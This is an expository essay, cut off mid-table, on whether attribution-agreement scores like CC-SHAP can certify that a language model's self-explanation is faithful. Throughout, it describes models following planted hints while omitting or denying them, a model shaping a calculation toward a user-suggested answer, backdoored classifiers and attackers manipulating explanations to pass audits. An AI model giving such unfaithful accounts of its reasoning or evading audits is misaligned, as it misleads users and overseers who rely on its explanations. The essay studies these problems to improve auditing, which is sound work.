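# Can agreement between answer and explanation attributions certify that a model's explanation is faithful?

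## Self-explanations, attributions and what a certificate would have to show

A self-explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Users read it to decide whether to trust the answer, and safety auditors read it for signs of what drove the decision. But the explanation is also model output, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer. One proposed check estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and scores how well the two sets of estimates agree.

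An experiment with planted hints shows the problem the check is meant to solve. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. They ran each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without one. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of runs ending in the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a run in which the model gave the hinted answer and argued for it in its written reasoning without mentioning the hint.

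They also tested how the hint influenced the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, pasted the part before the cut under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The more reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to go back and reconsider, rather than acting through any single sentence.

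Omissions like this are common, though how common depends on the model and the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 responses, from twelve open-weight reasoning models, that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Young counted keywords, a rough method that misses paraphrases. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted an answer in the metadata around a question and tested eleven models. All of them chose the planted answer more often than they did without the hint. The rate of following the hint without acknowledging it exceeded the rate of choosing that answer without the hint by 3 percentage points in the least affected models and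 by 38 in GPT-5.5. When decoding the hint required some arithmetic, this excess nearly disappeared for most models.

### Faithful, plausible, self-consistent

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of self-explanation by order. A post-hoc explanation follows the answer, while a chain of thought comes first, so the answer can depend on that explanation. "Self" refers only to the task. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term does not imply that the model looks inward or has privileged access to its own workings.

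An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that had no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation. Language models are likely to produce such explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and cite studies in which people found them persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

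One might also require that the answer depend on the chain of thought. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires only that the text reflect the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, which requires both. Dependence alone is not enough. In the professor experiment, the pasting test showed that the written reasoning pushed the model towards (B), but that reasoning left out the hint that had shaped it. In what follows, "faithful" means accurate as a description.

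Self-consistency here means agreement among a model's own outputs, or among the inputs on which those outputs depend. (The term also refers to an unrelated method of sampling many answers and taking the majority.) Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that existing tests of faithfulness actually measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's inputs with its outputs and never examine the computation between them.

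### Why the truth is usually missing

Grading an explanation for faithfulness requires knowing what produced the answer, and Karvonen and colleagues observe that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Human judges cannot supply them because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write an answer key of correct explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank add that no one knows how seven billion parameters interact to produce a single prediction, so asking annotators to rate faithfulness would only measure plausibility.

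Planted hints are the main way around this problem. The experimenter removes the hint and runs the model again, and if the answer changes, the hint mattered. But this tests only one cause, which the experimenter chose beforehand. It shows that an explanation of answer (B) that omits the professor is incomplete, but not what a complete explanation would contain. Success on hints also may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts, whose method for training models to explain themselves gained 35 percentage points in a hint setting but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

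Researchers therefore use proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results vary across tasks and models. They are also better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one counterexample is enough to discredit an explanation method, while proving a method faithful could require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no test, and proposed asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

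### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution assigns each word of the prompt a number for how much that word contributed to an output. (Models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter yet.) For this purpose, the number is usually a Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the words, and the winnings are a number taken from the model, such as the probability it gives to its answer.

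The calculation needs that number for every coalition, meaning every subset of the words that one might keep while treating the rest as absent. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes the routine: query the model with the full prompt, form the coalitions, and query it again for each. Something has to stand in for the absent words, and this stand-in is the baseline. Write *N* for the set of all *n* words and *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the words in *S* are present. The Shapley value of word *j* is then

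$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what word *j* adds when the words in *S* are already there. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those words come before *j*. So the Shapley value is a word's average effect when words enter one at a time, taken over every order. (Parcalabescu and Frank print (*n* − 1)! where the standard formula has *n*!. This multiplies every value by *n*, and the factor cancels when they turn the values into proportions.)

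Suppose a model must say whether the review "not bad" is positive. With two words, there are only two orders. Suppose also that the probability of the answer "positive" is 0.5 with neither word present, 0.3 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone, and 0.8 with both.

| Order of entry | What "not" adds | What "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
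| Average (Shapley value) | +0.25 | +0.05 |

"Bad" gets an attribution near zero, although deleting it from the full review would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.3. Its effect is strongly positive after "not" and strongly negative without it, so the two nearly cancel when averaged.

Parcalabescu and Frank chose Shapley values for CC-SHAP, their agreement score, because of four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output with every word absent. In the example, 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8 − 0.5.
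- Symmetry: two words that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output, whatever other words are present, gets zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two scores, a word's value for the sum is the sum of its values for each score.

These guarantees concern fair division, and they hold for whatever numbers *v* supplies, even for prompts missing so many words that no user would send them. Exact calculation is also infeasible for most prompts, because each additional word doubles the number of coalitions. Twenty words give more than a million, so in practice researchers estimate the attributions from a sample of coalitions.

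### The proposal, and three uses for it

The proposal is to compute one attribution for the answer and another for the explanation, measure how similar they are, and treat the explanation as faithful if the same words drive both. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the comparison with a prompt in which the word "NLP" matters most to the answer. An explanation that also depends heavily on "NLP" counts as consistent, and one that depends on the word "best" does not. The explanation's attribution measures how much each prompt word made the model more or less likely to write that explanation, not whether the explanation mentions the word. Admoni and colleagues present the resulting number as self-consistency, as do Parcalabescu and Frank, who regard agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Going from agreement to faithfulness requires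 an extra inference, and how well supported that inference must be depends on how the result will be used.

The least demanding use of such a score is to compare models on average. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used CC-SHAP as one of two faithfulness metrics for free-text explanations to test whether quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, makes self-explanations worse. It found modest average declines in faithfulness, of up to 3.9%. A score can be wrong about many individual explanations and still be useful for this comparison if it errs in much the same way for both versions of the model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly distinguishes faithfulness on one question from faithfulness over a dataset, and the second is what someone choosing between models wants to know.

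Flagging suspicious cases for review is more demanding because the score must rank individual cases. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, used a different score to detect text classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training that forces a label the attacker chose. They measured how closely the wording of a classifier's short explanation followed the input text, and set the threshold on 256 clean examples so that about 5% of clean inputs would go to review. The 5% figure limits false alarms but doesn't measure missed attacks. A check that flagged 5% of cases at random would meet the same limit and miss 95% of the attacks. Liu and Zou therefore report missed attacks separately, and warn against treating explanations as certificates of correctness.

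The most ambitious use is certifying a single explanation. An auditor has one answer and one explanation, sees a high agreement score, and relies on the explanation because of it. From here on, a certificate means a passed check with a stated bound on how often unfaithful explanations pass under stated conditions. For example, the bound might be that at most one unfaithful explanation in a hundred scores above 0.8. Establishing it requires collecting explanations already known to be unfaithful and counting how many pass, but the ground truth needed to identify them is missing.

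The conditions matter because unfaithfulness varies widely by model and type of hint. In Young's data, the share of cases in which hint-related words appeared only in the preliminary reasoning ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. It was 38.7% for hints that appealed to a professor and 72.2% for hints about the model's own earlier answer. An error rate measured on one mixture of models and hints could therefore be far off for another. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that a safety case based on reading a model's chain of thought has to be made separately for each model. Although that is a different kind of oversight, the same probably applies to attribution scores.

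A certificate must also remain valid when a model has been trained to pass it. Developers may train on the score in the hope of getting more faithful explanations, or an attacker may do so to get past the audit. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used several existing metrics as training rewards. These metrics test whether the answer changes when steps in a chain of thought are deleted or errors are inserted, so they are not attribution scores. The aim was to make the answer depend more on the reasoning, but the training led to less informative reasoning and less self-correction. Liu and Zou tested the adversarial case, in which attackers manipulated the explanation along with the label. Extra probes recovered some of the signal, but the gap remained.

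Whether a check can certify faithfulness depends largely on how far the model controls what gets checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined models that report how much each factor influenced a decision, with an auditor who can verify only some of the factors. If the report determines which factors the auditor verifies, a scoring rule that rewards accuracy does not guarantee truthful reports, because a model can gain by leaving a factor out. Choosing a small share of the checked factors independently of the report removes that incentive. An agreement score avoids part of this problem because it computes a contribution for every word of the prompt, whether or not the explanation mentions it. But one of the two attributions it compares is computed for the explanation's own text, which training can change.

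## How prompt contributions become one agreement score

The idea of comparing attributions for an answer and its explanation is older than CC-SHAP. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, asked whether the input words that matter for a model's label also matter for its rationale, their term for a free-text explanation. (Wu and Mooney had used a similar kind of agreement in 2019 to train a system that explained its answers about images.) Wiegreffe et al. fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to write a label followed by a rationale. For example, given a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model picks "have fun" from the options and then gives a reason.

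Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients rather than Shapley values. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in a word's numerical representation would change the model's score for an output word. They added up these effects over the words of the label to get one attribution, and over the words of the rationale to get the other. To compare the two indirectly, they ranked the input words by one attribution, masked the top 10, 20 or 30% throughout the dataset, retrained the model on the masked text, and measured how much worse the other output became. As a baseline, they masked the same share of words at random.

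For labels, the damage is a loss of accuracy. For rationales, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the accuracy of two further models, one that answered from the question alone and one that also received the rationale, and took the difference as the quality of the rationale. This measure falls as rationales get worse, but climbs back towards zero once they turn into gibberish, because the second model then seems to ignore them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore had to interpret a difference from random masking in opposite ways before and after the low point.

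Masking the words that mattered most for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking, but less than masking the words that mattered most for the label. Masking the label's important words also made the rationales worse than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets, two of commonsense questions and one of sentence pairs. When the researchers instead added random noise to the input representations, labels and rationales degraded at about the same noise level.

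Wiegreffe and colleagues set a low bar for passing, requiring only that masking guided by at least one of the attributions damage the other output notably more than random masking did. Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the models passed, and suspected that loose thresholds and untested design choices had helped. Wiegreffe and colleagues themselves already regarded agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Their result also described whole datasets and required retraining the model for each level of masking, so nobody could judge a particular explanation from it. CC-SHAP scores each explanation without retraining.

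### The calculation, step by step

One of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples asks which of two sentences is against common sense: (A) "Lobsters live in the ocean" or (B) "Lobsters live in the mountains". A chat version of LLaMA 2, an open-weight model from Meta, picks (B). The experimenter then asks why it chose (B), and the model replies that lobsters are marine animals. To score this explanation, Parcalabescu and Frank proceed as follows, counting in tokens rather than words:

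1. Choose a sample of coalitions of the prompt's tokens.
2. Run the model on each coalition and record the probability it gives to its original answer.
3. Estimate each prompt token's Shapley value from the differences between these probabilities.
4. Divide each Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values of all of them. The results are ratios between −1 and 1, and their sizes add up to 1.
5. Do the same for every token of the explanation, then average the ratios over those tokens. (An answer of several tokens gets the same treatment.)
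6. Take the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios and the explanation's average ratios.

In symbols, let $\phi_j^t$ be the Shapley value of prompt token *j* for output token *t*, and let *T* be the number of output tokens. The ratio, the average and the score are

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t,\qquad \text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j c_j^{A}\,c_j^{E}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^{A})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^{E})^2}}$$

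where *A* stands for the answer and *E* for the explanation.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, whose Shapley values for the answer are 0.40, 0.10 and 0. The explanation has two tokens, whose ratios are already known.

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Prompt token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Answer, ratios | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| First explanation token, ratios | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
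| Second explanation token, ratios | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Explanation, average ratios | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The cosine multiplies the two sets of ratios token by token, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists when one treats them as vectors:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.375+0.2\times0.125+0\times0.25}{0.825\times0.468}=\frac{0.325}{0.386}\approx0.84$$

The score is high because prompt token 1 dominates both lists, even though prompt token 3 had no effect on the answer but a quarter of the weight in the explanation. The score is also far above what real models usually get. Parcalabescu and Frank's averages over 100 examples were between −0.37 and 0.35.

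*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), a follow-up on models that also process images, describes a score of 1 as identical contributions, −1 as exact opposites and 0 as uncorrelated. The description of 0 is only loosely right, because a correlation measures each value against the average of its list and a cosine does not. Two lists of mostly positive numbers therefore get a positive cosine even when they have little in common. For example, the ratios (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) put the tokens in opposite orders of importance, and their correlation is −0.93, but their cosine is 0.76. The meaning of a score of 0.76 thus depends on how often the attributions for a given kind of prompt contain negative values.

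### What so few model runs can measure

A prompt of 100 tokens has about 10<sup>30</sup> coalitions. Parcalabescu and Frank sample only 2*n* + 1 coalitions for a prompt of *n* tokens, which is 201 for this prompt. They describe the sampling as random but do not explain how they compute Shapley values from the sampled runs. Shapley values are defined using pairs of coalitions that differ in a single token, and a few hundred coalitions picked at random would almost never include such a pair.

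*Shapley Values* (2025) discusses two popular ways around this. KernelSHAP fits a simple additive model to the sampled coalitions by weighted regression. PermutationSHAP follows complete orders of the tokens, changing one token between consecutive runs. The documentation of the R function *permshap* describes the version that needs the fewest runs. It starts with every feature present, removes them all one at a time in a random order, and then puts them back in the same order. This takes 2*n* distinct runs and gives two estimates for each feature. The budget of 2*n* + 1 therefore matches one order and its reverse almost exactly, although Parcalabescu and Frank do not name this method.

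According to the documentation of SHAP, a widely used Python library for computing Shapley values, one order and its reverse give exact values if the features interact at most in pairs. *Shapley Values* proves this for paired sampling in general. Suppose a token adds a fixed amount of its own, plus a bonus or penalty for each other token already present. Any other token comes before it in exactly one of the two orders, so the average of the two estimates includes half of each bonus or penalty. The token's Shapley value also includes half of each, because any other token comes before it in half of all possible orders. The "not bad" example had only two words, so one order and its reverse covered every possible order.

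The guarantee does not hold for three-way interactions. Suppose the model is 0.6 more likely to answer (B) when the label "(B)", the word "mountains" and the phrase "against common sense" are all present, and the whole increase disappears if any one of them is removed. If each is treated as a single unit, its correct Shapley value is 0.2. When they are added in the order label, "mountains", phrase, the phrase completes the set and gets the full 0.6. In the reverse order, the label gets it. Averaging the two orders gives 0.3 for the label, 0 for "mountains" and 0.3 for the phrase, so "mountains" appears irrelevant although the answer depends on it as much as on the other two.

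This error can make the agreement score too low or too high. If an explanation token depends on the same three units in exactly the same way, but the random order for the explanation puts the label in the middle, the estimates are (0.3, 0, 0.3) for the answer and (0, 0.3, 0.3) for the explanation. The score is then 0.5 when it should be 1. Using the same order for both would correct this score but distort others. If the explanation depended only on the label and the phrase acting together, its correct values would be (0.3, 0, 0.3), and its true agreement with the answer would be 0.82. With "mountains" in the middle of the shared order, the estimated agreement would be 1.

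Adding up the attributions does not catch such errors. By the efficiency property, Shapley values sum to the total change in the output, and the values in the example do (0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6). SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notebook notes that the method produces the correct sum however few runs it is given, even though the individual values are approximate.

Sampling more orders reduces the error. One of SHAP's interfaces uses ten by default, and each takes about 2*n* runs. *Shapley Values* also proves that the errors of both sampling methods approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, so a researcher can attach a margin of error to each estimate. A single order and its reverse don't provide the spread needed to estimate that margin. An auditor would also need a margin for the cosine itself, which combines the errors of every prompt token. Averaging over a long explanation doesn't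 help much if the same coalitions are used for every explanation token, because the tokens then share the same error.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often three or more tokens interact, which is probably often. To answer the lobster question, a model needs the label, the sentence it belongs to and the instruction to find the false one, each of which spans several tokens.

### Weak tokens and opposite signs

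Dividing each token's Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values makes tokens comparable. If a model produces one explanation token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.05, the raw values for the first will usually be much larger. Without the division, a few tokens would dominate the average. When the answer is a single token, dividing its values doesn't change the score, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of each list. The division then matters only for the explanation, where it gives every token the same weight.

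That includes tokens that hardly depend on the prompt. After "on the other", nearly any model will continue with "hand", whatever the question was. Suppose the answer's Shapley values are again (0.40, 0.10, 0), and the explanation has three tokens. The first has the same values as the answer, and the other two are near-automatic continuations, each with values of (−0.002, 0, 0.002). Adding up the raw values gives an agreement of almost exactly 1. The division turns each of the tiny sets into (−0.5, 0, 0.5), so prompt token 3 now has the largest positive value for two of the three explanation tokens, and the score drops to −0.14.

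Parcalabescu and Frank noticed the problem and added a check for explanation tokens with little or no contribution from the prompt. They found very few. But they do not report the check's threshold, and a token just above it still counts in full. Sampling error is also largest relative to the signal for weak tokens, so the division can amplify noise along with real effects.

Another flaw is that opposite signs cancel in the step 5 average. In the worked example, prompt token 2 made the first explanation token more likely and the second less likely, so its ratios of 0.5 and −0.25 averaged to 0.125. If the second ratio had been −0.5, the average would have been zero, the same as for a prompt token that never affected the explanation. With the original ratios, averaging absolute values instead would give (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) and lower the score from 0.84 to 0.78.

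Absolute values hide whether a word pushed the model towards its answer or away from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues used them anyway. They had to reduce the gradient for each word, a list of several hundred numbers, to a single number, and found that summing absolute values identified important words better than a plain sum, in which positive and negative numbers offset each other. They established this before using the attributions for anything else, by masking the words each method ranked highest and retraining the model. Parcalabescu and Frank rely instead on the mathematical properties of Shapley values, but those properties apply to each output token separately and do not determine how to combine the attributions for sixty explanation tokens into one list.

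In the 2024 follow-up, Parcalabescu and Frank call averaging a fair strategy because they expect all tokens to be equally important, but say they cannot certify that it is better than the alternatives. Their expectation seems doubtful for explanations. If a model wrote a sixty-token argument for (B) that included "professor" once, that token would make up a sixtieth of the average, the same as each comma. But an auditor would most like to know whether the professor influenced the answer.

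### What stays in view

A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it. When the model in the lobster example explains its choice, its input therefore contains the original question, the answer (B) and the request for a reason. The score compares contributions only for the tokens of the original question, because only those were also in the input when the model chose its answer.

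Because the model can see its answer when it writes the explanation, it can read that the choice was (B) and construct a case for (B) without using whatever led to that choice. Suppose the question's tokens contribute 0.02 in total to some word of the explanation, while the visible answer contributes 0.50. Step 4 divides the question's contributions by their own sum, so the score is the same as if they had totalled 0.52. The score depends on how the question's influence is divided among its tokens, regardless of how large that influence is. Hiding the answer is hardly an option, since the explanation has to be about that answer, but one could report the answer's contribution next to the score.

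Parcalabescu and Frank compute contributions for each explanation token, but their description does not specify whether they keep the earlier explanation tokens fixed when they remove parts of the question. Keeping them fixed is the natural choice because the calculation needs the probability of a particular token at a particular position. It also allows a single run on a coalition to yield the probabilities of all the explanation tokens.

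In that case the attribution covers only direct influence. Suppose the word "lobsters" in the question raises the probability that the model writes "marine" from 0.1 to 0.9. After "marine", the model writes "animals" 95% of the time, whether or not the question contains "lobsters", and it never writes "animals" without "marine" before it. With "marine" fixed, removing "lobsters" has no effect on "animals", so "lobsters" gets credit for "marine" but none for "animals". If "marine" were not fixed, removing "lobsters" would cut the probability of "animals" from 0.855 to 0.095.

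As an explanation gets longer, more of the question's influence passes through words the model has already written. This matters for cases like the professor's hint, which Macar and colleagues found to work through many small choices during the reasoning. If a hint turned the argument towards (B) in the explanation's first sentence, it might contribute almost nothing directly to later sentences. Fixed text also produces more of the weak tokens described above, since words such as "animals" in this example depend on the words around them and hardly on the question.

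If a chain of thought stays in the model's context while the experimenter removes parts of the question, the model can often get the answer from the reasoning, so the words that shaped the reasoning get little credit for the answer. When a faithful chain of thought fully determines the answer, the question's direct contributions would be small, and the ratios would be calculated from them as if the question had no other influence on the answer.

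### When the output is random

Everything so far assumes that running the model twice on the same coalition gives the same number. CC-SHAP meets this condition, apart from small numerical differences, because it uses the probability of a given token rather than newly generated text. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, which is one reason Parcalabescu and Frank tested only open models. Without the probabilities, an experimenter must have the model write a new answer for each coalition and convert the text into a number. That number changes between runs because models normally pick their words partly at random.

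*llmSHAP* analyses which Shapley properties still hold when values come from random draws, and efficiency does not. In the "not bad" example, the probability of "positive" for "not" alone is used twice, first to calculate what "not" adds and then to calculate what "bad" adds after it. If that probability is fixed at 0.3, the two uses cancel when the attributions are summed. With random draws, the model might return 0.3 the first time and 0.4 the second. In that order "bad" then adds 0.4 instead of 0.5, so its attribution falls from 0.05 to 0, and the attributions add up to 0.25 although the output still rose by 0.3.

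Symmetry and the dummy property still hold, but only for measured effects. When outputs are random, two words rarely have the same measured effect in every coalition, even if the model treats them alike. A word that the model ignores also rarely has a measured effect of zero in every coalition, so it will get a nonzero attribution whenever the runs with and without it happen to differ.

Caching restores all three properties. The experimenter runs the model once per coalition, stores the result, and reuses it whenever that coalition comes up again. For ten features, this cuts an exact calculation from 10,240 runs to 1,024. But each stored result is one random draw, so a second audit with an empty cache would produce different attributions that satisfy the same properties. *llmSHAP* warns that caching may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several runs per coalition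 brings the attributions closer to those for the model's average behaviour. Efficiency still fails if the experimenter draws a new average each time a coalition comes up, though usually by less.

Methods that need less computation lose more of the Shapley properties. *llmSHAP* examines two: removing one feature at a time from the full prompt, and using a sliding window that tests coalitions of neighbouring features while keeping everything else. The first loses efficiency and the second loses both efficiency and symmetry, even when the output is deterministic. In "not bad", for example, removing one word at a time gives "not" 0.7 and "bad" 0.5, which violates efficiency because they total 1.2 when the output rose by only 0.3.

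Researchers compared these methods on GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. They listed a patient's symptoms, asked for the likeliest disease, and measured how similar in meaning the answer for each subset of symptoms was to the answer for the full list. They compared each method's attributions with those from the full calculation without a cache. The cached version's attributions stayed closest as the number of symptoms varied, those from removing one symptom at a time fluctuated most, and those from a window of three symptoms fell in between. However, the full calculation was itself random, so the reference attributions also varied.

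Randomness in a model's output tends to lower its agreement score, because the noise in the answer's attribution is independent of the noise in the explanation's. A model whose answer and explanation depended on exactly the same words would still score below 1, and its score would fall further as its output became more random. A difference between two models' scores would then partly reflect how random their outputs are.

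### The case for the score, and its cost

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP because of problems with earlier tests, most of which change the input and check whether the answer changes. In one, a separately trained model inserts words into the question, and the explanation fails if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. Another uses planted hints like the professor's. Each test requires someone to judge from the explanation's meaning whether it mentions a particular influence, and several need a helper model or annotated data. CC-SHAP needs none of these, and it applies to explanations written before or after the answer.

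CC-SHAP also gives each example a continuous score between −1 and 1 and shows which tokens are responsible for it, while the older tests mostly return a pass or a fail. This matters most for models that rarely change their answers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, often gave the same answer after the input was edited, so it scored either 0% or 100% faithful depending on whether a test counted a changed answer as faithful or unfaithful, though its CC-SHAP values varied from example to example.

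The 2024 follow-up gives an example of why judging meaning is hard. A model answering questions about images placed a horse "on the sidewalk". With an irrelevant phrase added to the question, it placed the horse at a "city intersection". Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nobody can tell from the outside whether the model meant the same thing both times. On questions with free-form answers like this one, tests that corrupted the chain of thought scored every tested model at almost exactly 0% or 100%. CC-SHAP compares numbers, so it doesn't require judging whether two answers mean the same thing.

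The claim that CC-SHAP needs no edited inputs is true only of specially written ones. Every coalition is an edited input, with anything from one token to the whole prompt missing. The score depends on how the model behaves on a couple of hundred of these inputs and on what replaces the missing tokens. The older tests, by contrast, give the model something close to a normal question.

Parcalabescu and Frank also report that the score is stable. They ran all the tests three times on 100 commonsense questions with seven models. The other tests varied considerably between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP varied very little. They attribute this to the prompt's contributions staying almost the same even when the explanations differed. However, they compared averages over the 100 questions, which can stay steady even when individual scores vary.

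This kind of stability also has a drawback. Two explanations of the same answer can give different reasons, and at most one of them may be right. If the contributions are nearly the same for both, the scores will be too, and they cannot help anyone choose between the explanations. The reported stability is therefore good evidence that the measurement is repeatable, but weaker evidence that it responds to the reasons an explanation gives.

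CC-SHAP took Parcalabescu and Frank about four minutes per example, longer than any of the other tests. The simplest of those need only two runs of the model, and the slowest took about three minutes because a helper model had to paraphrase the chain of thought. Images make prompts longer, which slows the calculation. In the follow-up, an example took about seven minutes on a single data-centre graphics card, and about 25 minutes for models that process each image at several resolutions.

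At four minutes each, scoring 1,000 explanations takes nearly three days on one machine. That may be acceptable for comparing models, but it is too slow for checking every answer in a live conversation. The running time also limits how far one can reduce the sampling error, because it grows with the number of model runs. Using ten orders instead of one would take roughly 40 minutes per explanation.

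## What agreement does and does not imply about an explanation

Even if the Shapley values were exact, it would be unclear what a high or low agreement score implies about an explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank consider agreement necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so they call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency.

On this view, a low score shows that an explanation is unfaithful, but a high score leaves open whether it is faithful. An auditor could still use the scores for screening, by discarding the low-scoring explanations and spending time on the rest. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) repeated the tests of Wiegreffe and colleagues on a system that selects commonsense statements to help it answer, and concluded that the system satisfied "the necessary conditions for faithful explanations". Parcalabescu and Frank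 are right that agreement isn't enough to establish faithfulness, but their claim that it is necessary is much more doubtful.

### A false statement with high agreement

Suppose a professor's hint towards (B) in the prompt changes the model's answer from (A) to (B). Asked why it chose (B), the model writes, "I set the professor's suggestion aside and worked it out myself." The statement is false, because without the hint the model would have answered (A). But the hint's words strongly affect the explanation as well as the answer, because without them the model would hardly have written about a professor. If the hint has a ratio of 0.7 for the answer and 0.6 for the explanation, and the rest of the question makes up the remainder, the score is 0.98.

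Suppose the model had instead written "I followed the professor's suggestion", which is true. Its attribution would be much the same, because this explanation also depends on the prompt mentioning a professor. The calculation uses the probabilities of the explanation's tokens, not their meaning, so reversing the claim need not change the score. When a true and a false explanation get the same score, no threshold can separate them.

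Real models often write something close to the false version. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 responses in which a hint had switched a model's answer to the hinted option. In a common pattern, the model noted that the professor had suggested B, described a careful analysis of its own, and concluded that it "also" arrived at B.

Young classified all the responses in more than one way. A pipeline of keyword patterns, with a panel of three language models for responses that matched no pattern, mostly detected whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Of the 2,034 responses that followed a professor's hint, the pipeline found an acknowledgement in 97%, and Claude classified the hint as a reason in 54%. In 883 of them (43%), the pipeline found an acknowledgement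 but Claude did not classify the hint as a reason. The same disagreement occurred in 41% of responses that followed hints about the model's own earlier answer, and in between 10 and 13% for the other three types of hint.

Models also differed widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study that produced these responses, reports that Qwen3.5-27B gave the professor as a reason in 24.2% of the relevant cases by Claude's count, although the pipeline found an acknowledgement in 98.9% of that model's responses to all hints. By Young's keyword count, words about the professor appeared in both the preliminary reasoning and the answer shown to the user in 58.8% of the cases that followed this hint.

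Not all of the 883 responses are denials. Some may mention the professor without saying whether the hint affected the answer. Young had no human labels to check Claude's judgements against, and nobody computed attributions for the responses. But the responses show that models often mention a hint without admitting that it decided the answer, and mentioning it would tend to raise an agreement score.

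The score should do better with some explanations that omit the hint. If the model defends (B) with chemistry that has little to do with the professor, the hint's words contribute less to the explanation and agreement falls. But agreement can also be high when an explanation omits the hint. Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly. When the user suggested an answer, the model chose steps that led to it. The suggestion shaped both the steps and the result, even though the text looked like an ordinary calculation.

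### Both needed, or either enough

Attributions also don't show how parts of a prompt combine. Suppose a model rejects a loan application that mentions a low income and large debts. The model might require both facts for a rejection (an AND rule) or only one of them (an OR rule). Both rules reject this application because it contains both facts.

| Rule | Order of entry | What income adds | What debts add |
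|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Income, then debts | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| AND | Debts, then income | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| AND | Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | Income, then debts | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
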